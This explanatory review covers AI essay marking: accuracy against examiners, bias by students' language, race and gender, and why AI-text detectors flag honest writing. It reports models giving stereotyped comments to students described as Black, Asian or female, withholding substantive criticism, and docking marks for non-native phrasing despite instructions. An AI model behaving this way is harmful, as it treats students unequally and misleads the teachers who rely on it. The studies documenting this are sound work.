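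Part of that gap may arise because human marks vary more for reasons unrelated to the essay, such as which examiner read it. The study also didn't change the style of an essay and ask for a new mark, so it can't prove that longer sentences caused higher marks. But if they did, a student could gain marks by having a chatbot make plain prose more elaborate, without improving the argument. Rewarding longer sentences could also affect some groups of students more than others.

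### Is AI generous or harsh?

When combined, the models in the psychology study marked 2 to 3 points below the examiners on average. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, August 2026) mostly found the opposite. In that study, two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university against seven criteria. The human markers gave an average of 66.1.

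| What ChatGPT received | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 Instant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric only | 1.2 higher (could be chance) | 3.6 lower |
| Rubric only, essays one after another in the same chat | 7.1 higher | 7.3 higher |
| Rubric and human marks | 2 to 4 higher | 2 to 4 higher |
| Rubric, human marks and comments | 5.2 higher | 2 to 4 higher |

The same version of ChatGPT could therefore mark harshly or generously depending on how the researchers used it. Kay and colleagues speculate that ChatGPT adjusted its standard as it marked more essays in one chat, but they didn't test this.

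Some models also mark more harshly than others. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested models that anyone can download, mainly on school essays. On a six-point scale, one model marked 1.47 points too low with a short instruction and 0.68 too low with a full rubric. Another model, given the same full rubric, was almost exactly right on average. Models were often especially harsh on grammar and spelling, so a study's results can also depend on the criteria it uses.

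The difference between the bioscience and psychology results is more likely to come from the models and instructions than from the choice of essays. A model that pulls marks towards the middle will look generous if a study includes many weak essays and harsh if it includes many strong ones. But ChatGPT usually overmarked the bioscience essays, even though their human marks were slightly higher than those of the psychology essays.

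In both studies, AI marks tended to be closer to the middle of the scale than human marks. In the bioscience study, the researchers' statistical model predicts an AI mark of about 66 for an essay with a human mark of 50, and 67 for one with a human mark of 80. The AI's overall marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it, and on a single criterion the gap reached 40. Kay and colleagues suggest that rubrics may be part of the problem, since the top grades often differ only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding", which experienced examiners learn to interpret.

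Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) tested two versions of one chatbot, both since overtaken by newer models, on 50 essays. That is too little evidence for its conclusion about generative AI in general. Only one academic had marked each essay, so some of the apparent AI errors may have been the examiner's.

### How well do examiners agree with each other?

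Human marks are an uncertain standard for judging AI marks. In *Assessing the assessors*, Hasan and Jones (2024) asked examiners at a UK dental school to think aloud while marking essays. The examiners interpreted the assessment differently, and all tended to rank essays against each other instead of judging each against the criteria.

Corsi and colleagues didn't have a second human mark for their essays, so they cite older studies for comparison. In one, by Dracup, marks from first and second markers on a UK psychology degree had correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. In another, by Laming, pairs of examiners who marked university exam answers independently had correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. The combined AI marks had correlations with human marks of 0.68 at Cambridge, 0.48 at Nottingham and 0.39 at Manchester. The AI was thus about as close to the examiner as a second examiner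 might be at Cambridge, barely so at Nottingham and not at Manchester. (These figures measure whether two markers put essays in a similar order, so they can't be compared directly with QWK.)

Disagreement between examiners also accounts for some of the pull towards the middle. An essay may get 75 partly because its examiner was generous, so a second examiner would tend to give it less. If two examiners used the same spread of marks and had a correlation of 0.6, the second would give the essays marked 75 and 50 about 70 and 55, a gap of 15 marks, which is still about twice the AI's gap of 7. The AI marks were also less spread out than the human marks at every university, which disagreement between examiners wouldn't explain.

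*Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) reports a QWK of 0.745 between human raters for a large collection of US school essays. The best model that Kucia and colleagues tested on the same collection reached 0.60.

Newer models have done better on British school exams. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used mock papers for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two examiners had independently marked each answer. In English, the QWK between the two examiners was 0.65, while GPT-5.5's average QWK with them was 0.75. A model can agree with examiners more than they agree with each other by giving marks that fall between theirs.

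The English results come from 899 answers to only eight questions, and all three researchers work for Medly AI, the company that supplied the mock exams. GCSE examiners also follow a detailed mark scheme, which probably makes their marks easier to predict than those given to university essays.

University exams in more technical subjects may suit AI better too. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports that, on a computer-science exam, the stronger commercial models agreed with human graders as closely as the graders agreed with each other. These models included Gemini 3 Flash, which had done much worse on the psychology essays. The ranking of models changed on a second computer-science exam, so results on one exam were a poor guide to choosing a model for another.

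At the other extreme, *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant agreement between five older models and human markers on 67 Italian psychology essays. The models also gave inconsistent marks when they assessed the same essays again. More recent models are largely consistent, but no study here shows one reliably matching examiners on university essays.

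### Comments that readers can't tell apart

AI comments are harder to distinguish from an examiner's than AI marks are. OpRaise showed AI and human comments to 14 staff and 11 students in focus groups. The human comments averaged 100 to 200 words, and the AI comments were three to eight times longer unless the researchers limited them. When the comments were the same length, participants struggled to tell which came from AI. Once they knew the source, they disagreed about which were better.

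The groups were small, and the report doesn't give the share of correct guesses. Feedback that sounds like an examiner's may not help the student, as the Zurich experiment showed.

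## Do AI marks and comments differ by students' language, race or gender?

AI models can comment differently on the same essay depending on how the user describes the student. In the main study of this, students described as Black, Hispanic, female or learning-disabled got more praise and less substantive criticism. Some studies of marks found that AI was harsher than examiners on particular groups, while others found little or no difference, and most of the gaps were small. Most of this research used older models and school or English-test essays, so it can't show how large the gaps would be in university marking.

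### Harsh to everyone, or harsher to some

A program that takes five marks off every essay is inaccurate but not biased, and a university could correct it by adding five marks.

A simple measure of bias is the group gap, which is the average AI-minus-human difference in one group less the same average in another. The marks in this example are invented:

| Group | Average human mark | Average AI mark | AI minus human |
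| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Native speakers | 64 | 60 | −4 |
| Non-native speakers | 61 | 54 | −7 |

The group gap is −7 − (−4), or −3. The AI gives both groups lower marks than the examiners do, but the shortfall is three marks larger for non-native speakers. Adding four marks to every essay would correct the native speakers' average but leave the non-native speakers' average three marks too low. Comparing only the AI averages would overstate the bias, because they differ by six marks and the examiners' averages already differ by three.

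A gap can also appear when the AI gives equally good essays the same mark. As the psychology study showed, models tend to pull marks towards the middle. If a model halved every essay's distance from 60, a group that averages 68 with examiners would drop 4 marks to 64, and one that averages 62 would drop 1 mark to 61. The group gap is again −3, but only because the first group wrote better essays. Researchers can check for this by comparing essays that examiners gave the same mark.

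A gap of zero doesn't prove that the marks are fair, either. If examiners mark one group three marks too low and the AI copies them, the gap will be zero even though that group's marks are still three too low.

### Where bias could come from

One source of bias is skewed training data. A model trained on little text in a dialect may treat that dialect's grammar as mistakes. A scoring program trained on human marks can also learn the examiners' prejudices. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) notes that older programs often inherited biases this way, with different results for pupils still learning English.

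A marker can also penalise language that the task doesn't test. Suppose a history essay is meant to assess argument, and a student leaves out "the" in several places. Taking off marks for this makes the assessment less valid and mainly disadvantages students who learned English later. The same deduction would be reasonable in a test of English.

A model might also infer a writer's unstated background from the essay and judge the work differently as a result. This is hard to distinguish from a penalty for the language itself, because the phrases that reveal a non-native writer are often the ones that would be penalised.

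### Essays by speakers of 11 languages

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 model on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test that universities use in admissions. The essays came from speakers of 11 first languages, with 1,100 essays for each language. Gayed had trained the model further on 480 other TOEFL essays and their human scores. The model scored each essay from 0 to 5, but the public data include only the examiners' ratings of low, medium or high.

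The model put between 76% and 80% of essays in the same band as the examiners, whatever the writer's first language, but its errors favoured some groups over others. Among essays that examiners rated high, it moved 44% of those by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers down to medium, compared with 21% of those by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. Among essays rated low, it moved up 34% of the East Asian group's essays and 52% of the European group's. Within each band, the European group scored between 0.21 and 0.33 points higher.

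The extra training doesn't seem to be the cause. It included similar numbers of essays by Korean speakers (56) and Spanish speakers (52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed didn't examine the much larger body of text that Google first trained Gemma on.

The gap may partly reflect real differences in quality. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, so one group's medium essays could be better than another's. The table compares how often examiners gave each group the top band with how far the model's scores were from the average for the band, in standard deviations:

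| First language | Rated high by examiners | Model's score relative to band average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

The languages are in almost the same order in both columns (a rank correlation of about 0.96), as one would expect if groups that write better English overall also write better essays within each band. Hindi speakers did better than Spanish speakers, and Arabic speakers did about as badly as Chinese speakers, so the pattern isn't simply a divide between European and East Asian languages.

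However, a model that deducted too many marks for language errors could produce the same order, because weaker groups probably make more such errors. Gayed concludes that deciding between these explanations would require the examiners' original scores or a second human marking.

The result probably isn't limited to Gemma. Gayed cites a study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a version of GPT-3.5 marked essays by speakers of four of these languages and also gave German speakers the most generous marks. But both studies used the same collection of essays, so the same doubt applies to both.

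### Can a model tell who is writing?

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model's marks depend on its ability to identify the writer's background. The Monash University researchers had GPT-4o mark 5,592 essays by US school pupils on six topics. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess from each essay whether the writer was a native English speaker and whether they were male or female.

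GPT-4o classified nearly every writer as a native or non-native speaker and was correct about 82% of the time, averaged across the topics. About 90% of the writers were native speakers, so labelling everyone "native" would have been more accurate. On the distance learning topic, however, a quarter of the writers were non-native and GPT-4o was correct 86% of the time, so it had some ability to tell the two groups apart.

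When GPT-4o correctly guessed a writer's language background, its marking errors were 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native writers, on a six-point scale. When it guessed wrongly or wasn't sure, its errors were 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers. The gap among correctly identified writers remained after the researchers controlled for the essays' human marks. These figures measure the size of the errors, not their direction, so they don't show whether non-native writers got marks that were too low.

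The finding is consistent with GPT-4o identifying a writer's background and marking differently because of it, but doesn't establish this. GPT-4o probably guessed correctly when an essay had the most obvious non-native features, and those features could have affected the mark directly. Also, only 561 of the writers were non-native, two-thirds of them wrote on the same topic, and the pattern was reversed on one of the other topics.

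GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only about 8% of essays. The study found few gender gaps in GPT-4o's marks, and those were close to zero.

### Marks by race

ETS, a large US testing organisation, found a gap for Asian American students. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes ETS's 2024 test of GPT-4o on 13,121 school essays that trained examiners had marked from 1 to 6. GPT-4o was given the examiners' scoring guide, but not sample essays or the students' race.

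The AI gave lower marks than the examiners to every group, averaging 2.8 compared with their 3.7. White, Black and Hispanic students each lost about 0.9 points on average. Asian American students lost about 1.1, dropping from 4.3 to 3.2, although their average was still the highest of any group. The ETS researchers considered this extra loss of about 0.2 points unfair and too large to ignore, but couldn't explain it.

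The pull towards the middle is one possible cause. Examiners gave Asian American students 0.6 points more than the average student, and GPT-4o gave them 0.4 points more. A model that shrank every difference between essays by a third would produce this gap without responding to anything specific to Asian American students. GPT-4o gave only three essays the top mark of 6, while the examiners gave it to 732. The article doesn't compare essays that received equal marks from the examiners, which would help to test this explanation.

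Older programs have sometimes erred the other way. ETS's e-rater tended to give TOEFL essays from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than examiners did. One suggested reason is that some students had memorised well-structured paragraphs that human readers easily recognised as off topic. Whether a program favours or disadvantages a group can therefore depend on which features of writing it rewards.

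In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) found only small differences between GPT-4o's marks and human marks in every group, using about 5,200 US school essays. They grouped pupils by race, gender, family income and whether they were still learning English. For Asian and Pacific Islander pupils, the group that lost most in the ETS test, the average AI and human marks didn't differ significantly.

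The instructions may explain some of the contrast, because Burleigh and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sample essay for each mark and told it how often examiners awarded that mark. But the studies also applied different standards. Burleigh and colleagues counted a difference as meaningful only if it reached half a standard deviation, and the ETS gap would probably have fallen below that threshold too.

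GPT-4o gave Black pupils considerably lower marks than Asian and Pacific Islander pupils, by 0.71 standard deviations. Examiners had also given Black pupils lower marks, so this gap isn't evidence that the AI added bias. Burleigh and colleagues point out that the gap could reflect unequal schooling, or bias among the examiners despite their anti-bias training. Comparing AI marks with human marks can't show which explanation is right.

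### Pupils still learning English

Huang and Wilson tested somewhat newer models on 541 essays by US pupils in grades 3 and 4, many still learning English. Each essay had a human mark between 6 and 30. Marks from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all agreed less closely with the human marks on English learners' essays than on other pupils' essays. For GPT-4o, the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.67 for English learners and 0.74 for other pupils.

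Huang and Wilson found no clear difference between English learners and other pupils in the average size of the three models' errors on the total mark. When they controlled for the human mark, they found a small difference, with English-learner status explaining about 1% to 2% of the variation in errors. PEG, an older scoring program, had average errors about 0.7 points larger for English learners. Language models may therefore have a smaller gap between the two groups than some earlier software, although the pupils were much younger than university students.

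Yancey and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that bias in GPT-4's marks for short essays by English learners didn't vary significantly with gender or first language. Together, these results make a large, general penalty for non-native writers unlikely, at least for these kinds of essay. They don't rule out small gaps, or larger ones on a particular task.

### The same answer in different English

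Comparing groups of students can't fully separate the quality of their work from the way they write. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only the language of an answer and having it marked again.

In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues did this with African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. They found 394 written maths answers by US school pupils that contained one of four features common in the dialect, such as the double negative in "We didn't get no cards". They made a copy of each answer with that feature changed to standard English.

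GPT-4o gave the originals an average of 1.36 out of 4 and the copies 1.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers changed one feature per answer and left other dialect features and spelling mistakes in place, so the two versions were often very similar. Markers also have less reason to judge the prose in a maths answer than in an essay.

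Telling GPT-4o to ignore the dialect raised the originals' marks by 0.34 points. But it raised the copies' marks too, by 0.26 points, so most of the increase was unrelated to the feature the researchers had changed. The new instructions also no longer required a "complete explanation or justification" for full marks, which could have made the marking more generous for everyone.

Siedahmed and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which researchers added features of African American English to essays. GPT-4's scores were slightly less biased than those of human markers, but its comments still singled out sentences that contained the dialect.

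A test of informal and non-native English found much larger penalties. For Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, the researchers wrote 60 good answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each in three ways intended to keep the content the same. They told two models to mark only the content, and explicitly not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English. The table shows the average loss for essay answers, out of 10:

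| Change to the answer | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The models took off few or no marks for the same changes in mathematics and programming, where a correct answer is easier to recognise. In essays, they took off marks for style despite being told to ignore it.

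If all non-native students wrote like the altered answers and examiners ignored their phrasing, the group gap would be around one mark in ten. Gaps on real essays are probably smaller, because students vary and few would use such phrasing throughout. The test included only 20 essay questions. No examiner marked the altered versions separately, so Jadhav and colleagues can't show that a person would have marked them more fairly, or that turning formal prose into slang left every argument as strong as before.

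### Comments that change with the student

Differences in comments are easier to miss than differences in marks because each student sees only their own comments. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) found them by repeatedly requesting comments on the same essays with different descriptions of the student. The title uses "marked" in the linguistic sense, to describe a group that people treat as a departure from the norm.

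The researchers took 600 persuasive essays by US eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a rock formation on Mars that looks like a face. They told GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models to act as an English teacher and write comments to help the student revise. Then they added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is female", and asked for comments again.

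To find what had changed, they looked for words that were significantly more common under one description than another in more than one model. The table gives some examples:

| Description | Compared with | More common words | Less common words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | White | great, powerful, experience, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning |
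| Asian | White | culture, respect, academic, polished | evidence, claim, vague |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, wonderful | explain, claim, data |
| English language learner | No description | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Learning disability | No description | great, let's, easier, shorter | analysis, argument, vague |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love | structure, clarity, nuanced |

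Some comments were openly stereotyped. One urged a student described as Black to consider how community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". Another told a student described as Asian to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail". Students described as white got more advice about evidence and argument structure.

Tan and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that teachers sometimes overpraise minority students' work and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. A model could have learned both habits from its training text. Tan and colleagues also argue that the comments implied limited English in Black students as well as in Hispanic and Asian students. Their word list gives little support for this, since "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were less common in comments to Black students than in those to white students.

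To measure the shift, the researchers counted how often the 20 most distinctive words for each description appeared. Describing a student as an English language learner raised the share of such words from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words counted. For Black students the share rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, and for female students only from 6.1% to 6.7%. These increases partly result from how the researchers chose the words, which they picked for being more common in those same comments.

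Describing a student as white also made the words associated with Black students more common, by 0.35 percentage points, so some of the effect comes from mentioning any race.

The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers replaced the explicit descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, though names associated with Black students still led to more of the words typical of comments to Black students. A student who pastes in an essay with a name at the top is therefore less likely to get stereotyped comments than one whose lecturer describes them to the model. A model might also receive descriptions automatically if a university connects its feedback tool to student records.

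A teacher may want some adaptation. A student with a learning disability might find shorter, plainer comments easier to use, and an English learner might welcome help with verbs. The concern is that these students got less help with their arguments, even though the essays were identical. The study counted words and had no students revise their work, so it can't show how much the missing criticism would have hurt their writing. In the Zurich experiment, the comments students liked best did little for their arguments, which suggests the harm could be real.

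### He, she and the words in the essay

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for gender differences in their comments on 600 school essays. One experiment described the writer as John at an all-boys school, Emily at an all-girls school or Alex at a mixed school. The other gave no description of the writer and swapped gendered words in the essay itself, such as "he" and "she".

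They converted each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how far apart the lists were for the two versions of each essay. The description of the student changed the comments from three of the six models, with a small effect in GPT-5 mini, a medium one in GPT-4o mini and a large one in Llama 3 8B. Replacing male words in the essay with female ones changed the comments slightly in all six models, but replacing female words with male ones had no clear effect in any model.

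This method can detect a difference without showing who is worse off. To find out, the researchers analysed samples of 50 comments from two of the older models. They concluded that comments to male students supported independence more, using suggestions such as "you could" instead of commands. But the difference they reported for GPT-4o mini is tiny. Supportive phrases occurred 28.0 times per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was unstated. The type of school also changed with the name, so gender may not explain all of the difference.

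Swapping gendered words can also change more than gender. In one essay, "Seagoing Cowboys" became "Seagoing Cowgirls", which might justify different comments. Du and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that gender cues can alter AI comments, but much weaker evidence that they make the comments worse for women. A lecturer can leave a student's name and pronouns out of the request, but the essay may still contain cues that affect the reply.

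## How do AI detectors work, and why do they flag human writing?

AI detectors measure how closely a text resembles the output of language models. People sometimes write text that resembles it too, so detectors flag some honest work. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, around a fifth of the flags could be wrong if few essays are AI-written. At that rate, an honest student who submits 30 essays could have about a one in four chance of being flagged at least once.

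Most detectors work in one of three ways. Some calculate how probable a text's words are according to a language model. Others compare these probabilities between two models, or between versions of the same text. A third group consists of classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on the same human-written academic texts and got false positive rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector.

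### How predictable are the words?

A language model can calculate the probability of each word in an existing text, given the words before it. AI-generated text tends to score high on this measure because models tend to generate probable words.

Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p(word given earlier words))

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model gives each one. Suppose the model gives four words the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms of these probabilities average −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is −2.30 and the perplexity is 10. A perplexity of 10 means the words were about as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely options.

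A simple detector might flag every text with a perplexity below 5, which would include the first example but not the second. But perplexity measures how predictable the words are, and people often write predictable sentences. Most readers could guess the next word of "The results suggest that further research is". Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that people writing in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary, technical subjects have standard phrases, and careful writers may remove the oddities that make prose harder to predict.

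Human writing also tends to look unusually predictable to a model if it was in the model's training data, according to Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). This may be why, in late 2022, a detector rated a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book about AI as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. An unpublished student essay shouldn't have this problem, but a long quotation in it might.

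### Comparing probabilities

Perplexity also depends on the topic. *DACTYL* (2025) notes that words that rarely appear together raise a text's perplexity, even if AI wrote it. A detector that uses only perplexity could therefore miss an AI essay on an unusual subject and flag a human essay on a familiar one.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) tries to correct for this by using two language models. Its detector, Binoculars, measures how unexpected the text is to one model, then how unexpected that model's predictions are to the other. It divides the logarithm of the first measure by the logarithm of the second, and a low result suggests AI. For example, text on an ordinary topic might give 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8. A strange topic makes the next word harder for any model to predict, so both numbers might rise, to 3.2 and 4, which still gives 0.8.

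DetectGPT uses a language model to compare the probability of a passage with that of slightly altered versions. Language models usually pick probable words, so most changes to their text make it less probable. Changes to human writing have a less consistent effect. A later method, Fast-DetectGPT, looks for a similar pattern without rewriting the passage.

These comparisons correct for some of perplexity's weaknesses, but they still depend on word probabilities. If a person chooses the same words a model would have chosen, the comparison can't distinguish the person's writing from the model's.

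### Learning from examples

To build a classifier, developers collect human and AI texts, label them and train a program to separate the two. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes two types. One uses features people have chosen, such as perplexity or sentence style, which makes its decisions easier to explain. The other adapts a language model to the task and learns directly from the text. It's often slightly more accurate on familiar kinds of writing, but it can get much worse on new ones, and it's hard to tell why it flagged a particular essay.

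Hao, a researcher at ETS, trained a separate detector for each of seven OpenAI models, using essays on two questions from a US graduate admissions test. Detectors trained on essays from one of the older models usually worked well on essays from the other older models, but poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. A detector trained on essays from all seven models worked well on each. A university therefore needs to know how recently the developers retrained its detector, since students may be using newer models.

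A classifier can learn any difference between its human and AI examples, even one that has little to do with authorship. For example, if the human examples contain more spelling mistakes, the classifier may treat correct spelling as a sign of AI. Callison-Burch says detectors respond to the word "delve", frequent dashes and ideas grouped in threes, although they weigh patterns across the whole text. People have these habits too, and models learned them from human writing.

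Formal vocabulary may also raise a score. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* that two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, tended to give higher scores to research abstracts with more long words and more words from a standard academic vocabulary list. The correlations were moderate (0.30 to 0.35) and came from a mixture of original abstracts and AI rewrites, so they don't prove that academic words cause false flags.

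Even text around the essay can affect the result. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed nearly 7,500 applications to a US master's programme. Removing headers, essay questions and leftover formatting from the files changed the label on 2.7% of the essays, mostly from AI to non-AI.

Asking a chatbot whether AI wrote an essay is not a good alternative to these methods. Hao says it produces many false positives and false negatives.

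### Where to draw the line

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. A higher threshold gives fewer false flags but misses more AI text.

*Who Writes What* (2025) shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. In a large test collection, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 47.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25, 23.2% at 0.5 and 1.7% at 0.95. The same threshold can also produce very different results in different detectors. At 0.5, GLTR flagged 99.3% of the human texts and Binoculars flagged none.

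Developers can set the threshold by running the detector on human texts and choosing the score that only 1% of them exceed. This works only if those texts resemble the ones the detector will check. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set one threshold to flag 5% of human passages from three sources combined. Among human passages of 50 tokens (words or word-pieces), it flagged 13.2% from Wikipedia but only 0.8% from news stories.

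Detectors are more likely to flag human writing when the passage is short, because an average over a few words varies more than an average over many. Similarly, ten coin tosses can easily give seven heads, but 200 tosses almost never give 140. Janga and Zhan calculate that if the average score of human writing stays the same, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of long human passages will wrongly flag 12.2% of passages a quarter as long. In their tests, a Binoculars threshold meant to flag 5% of 200-token passages flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages.

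However, with the same approach, a simpler detector flagged only 1% of the 10-token passages. This detector measured only word probabilities, and short human passages look less predictable because the model has little context. Short answers aren't always more likely to be falsely flagged, but a threshold chosen for full essays can't be trusted for them.

If human and AI writing overlap, no threshold can eliminate both false positives and false negatives. Schnell imagines equal numbers of human and AI essays and an ideal detector that can calculate exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. The detector makes the fewest errors by always choosing the likelier source, but it is wrong whenever the less likely source wrote the essay. Its average error rate is half the overlap, so if the two kinds of writing overlap by 10%, even this detector will misclassify 5% of the essays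 on average.

Some students' writing may overlap with AI output much more than others'. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers students whose writing is so close to AI output that any detector would flag the two at rates within five percentage points of each other. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays would then flag at least 75% of these students' honest essays. If these students make up 10% of all students, the overall false positive rate is at least 7.5%.

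Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and the true overlap seems to be much smaller in at least some kinds of writing. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of 306 research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, but flagged 97% of the abstracts that AI wrote for the same articles. This suggests an overlap of no more than about 3%, though there could still be a small group of students whose writing is much closer to AI's.

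Detectors also miss far more AI text when someone deliberately disguises it, so an essay without a flag isn't necessarily the student's own work.

### What does a score of 80% mean?

Schnell points out that a score of 80% could be the share of sentences that look AI-written, a ranking against other texts, or a raw score that the company has converted to a percentage. A reader may take any of these for an 80% chance that the student cheated.

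Even when a detector's score is a real probability, it applies only to the mix of human and AI essays that the company used to calculate it. Suppose a company tests its detector on equal numbers of each, and 80% of the essays that score "80%" are AI-written. That score is then four times as common among AI essays as among human ones. In a course where 5% of essays are AI-written, there are 19 human essays for every AI essay. The score will therefore appear on 19 human essays for every four AI ones, so the chance that AI wrote an essay with that score is 4 in 23, or about 17%. Even if a student did use AI, whether that was cheating depends on what the course allowed.

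The same problem affects detectors that give only a flag. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 essays if a detector caught 80% of AI essays and had a 1% false positive rate:

| Share of essays written by AI | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 80 of 8,000 | 80 of 1,680 (5%) |
| 5% | 400 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 95 of 495 (19%) |
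| 1% | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 99 of 179 (55%) |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but its flags become less reliable as AI essays become rarer, because there are fewer correct flags to outnumber the false ones. If more students use AI to write their essays, each flag is more likely to be correct, but the number of honest students who are flagged hardly falls.

A university rarely knows which row applies to it. The share of checked essays that are AI-written also depends on how staff choose them. If a lecturer runs the detector only on essays with invented references, for example, a larger share of them is probably AI-written than in the class as a whole, so a flag is more likely to be correct.

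### Thirty honest essays

A student may submit dozens of essays during a degree. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a student who submits 30 honest essays has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^30). With a 0.1% false positive rate, the chance is about 3%.

Isley and colleagues' data allow a small check of this reasoning, because applicants submitted about five essays each and the 2020 essays were written before ChatGPT existed. On its loosest setting, GPTZero falsely flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays, and 6.4% of applicants had at least one essay flagged, close to the roughly 6.8% expected if errors were independent. On its strictest setting, it flagged 0.1% of essays and at least one essay from 0.7% of applicants.

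A detector's errors may not be fully independent over a whole degree. Garland argues that each student has their own false positive rate, which depends on how they write. Suppose the rate is 10% for one student in ten and zero for everyone else. The average is still 1%, but after 30 essays only about 10% of students will have been falsely flagged, with an average of three flags each, compared with 26% if every student had a 1% rate.

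This affects how a university should interpret repeated flags. If errors were independent, only about 0.3% of honest students would get three or more flags in 30 essays, so three flags would look like strong evidence. In the example with unequal rates, about 6% of honest students would get that many because they write in a style that the detector tends to flag.

A second detector may repeat the first one's mistake if both learned from similar examples. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used several detectors to estimate how much of the web is AI-written. They didn't count the commercial version of Pangram as independent evidence because its errors were too similar to those of the free version.

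### When AI wrote only part of it

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that either a person or AI wrote each essay, but many students combine the two. One might write a draft and ask AI to correct the grammar, another might write every sentence from an AI outline, and a third might supply the argument and rewrite an AI draft. Schnell notes that "AI-written" could mean that AI came up with the ideas, planned the structure or chose the words, and AI may have done only some of these.

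Companies have to define "AI written" before they can label their training examples. According to Isley and colleagues, GPTZero's "AI written" category includes human text that AI has rewritten. By that definition, a flag is correct for a student who did all the research and reasoning and then had a chatbot reword the essay, but it is misleading if the university wants to know whether the student did the thinking.

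Karr and colleagues tested how detectors respond to different amounts of AI help. They took the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash either reword them or write new ones from the full articles. The table shows how many the detectors flagged:

| Version of the abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Reworded by AI with access to the article | 80% | 45% |
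| Written by AI from the article | 97% | 84% |

Abstracts written with more AI help were flagged more often, but a flag alone couldn't show whether AI had reworded an abstract or written it from scratch. Karr and colleagues treat light rewording as a stand-in for help that a university might allow. However, they told Gemini to improve the prose, which goes further than correcting grammar, so the results don't show how often abstracts would be flagged after only a grammar check.

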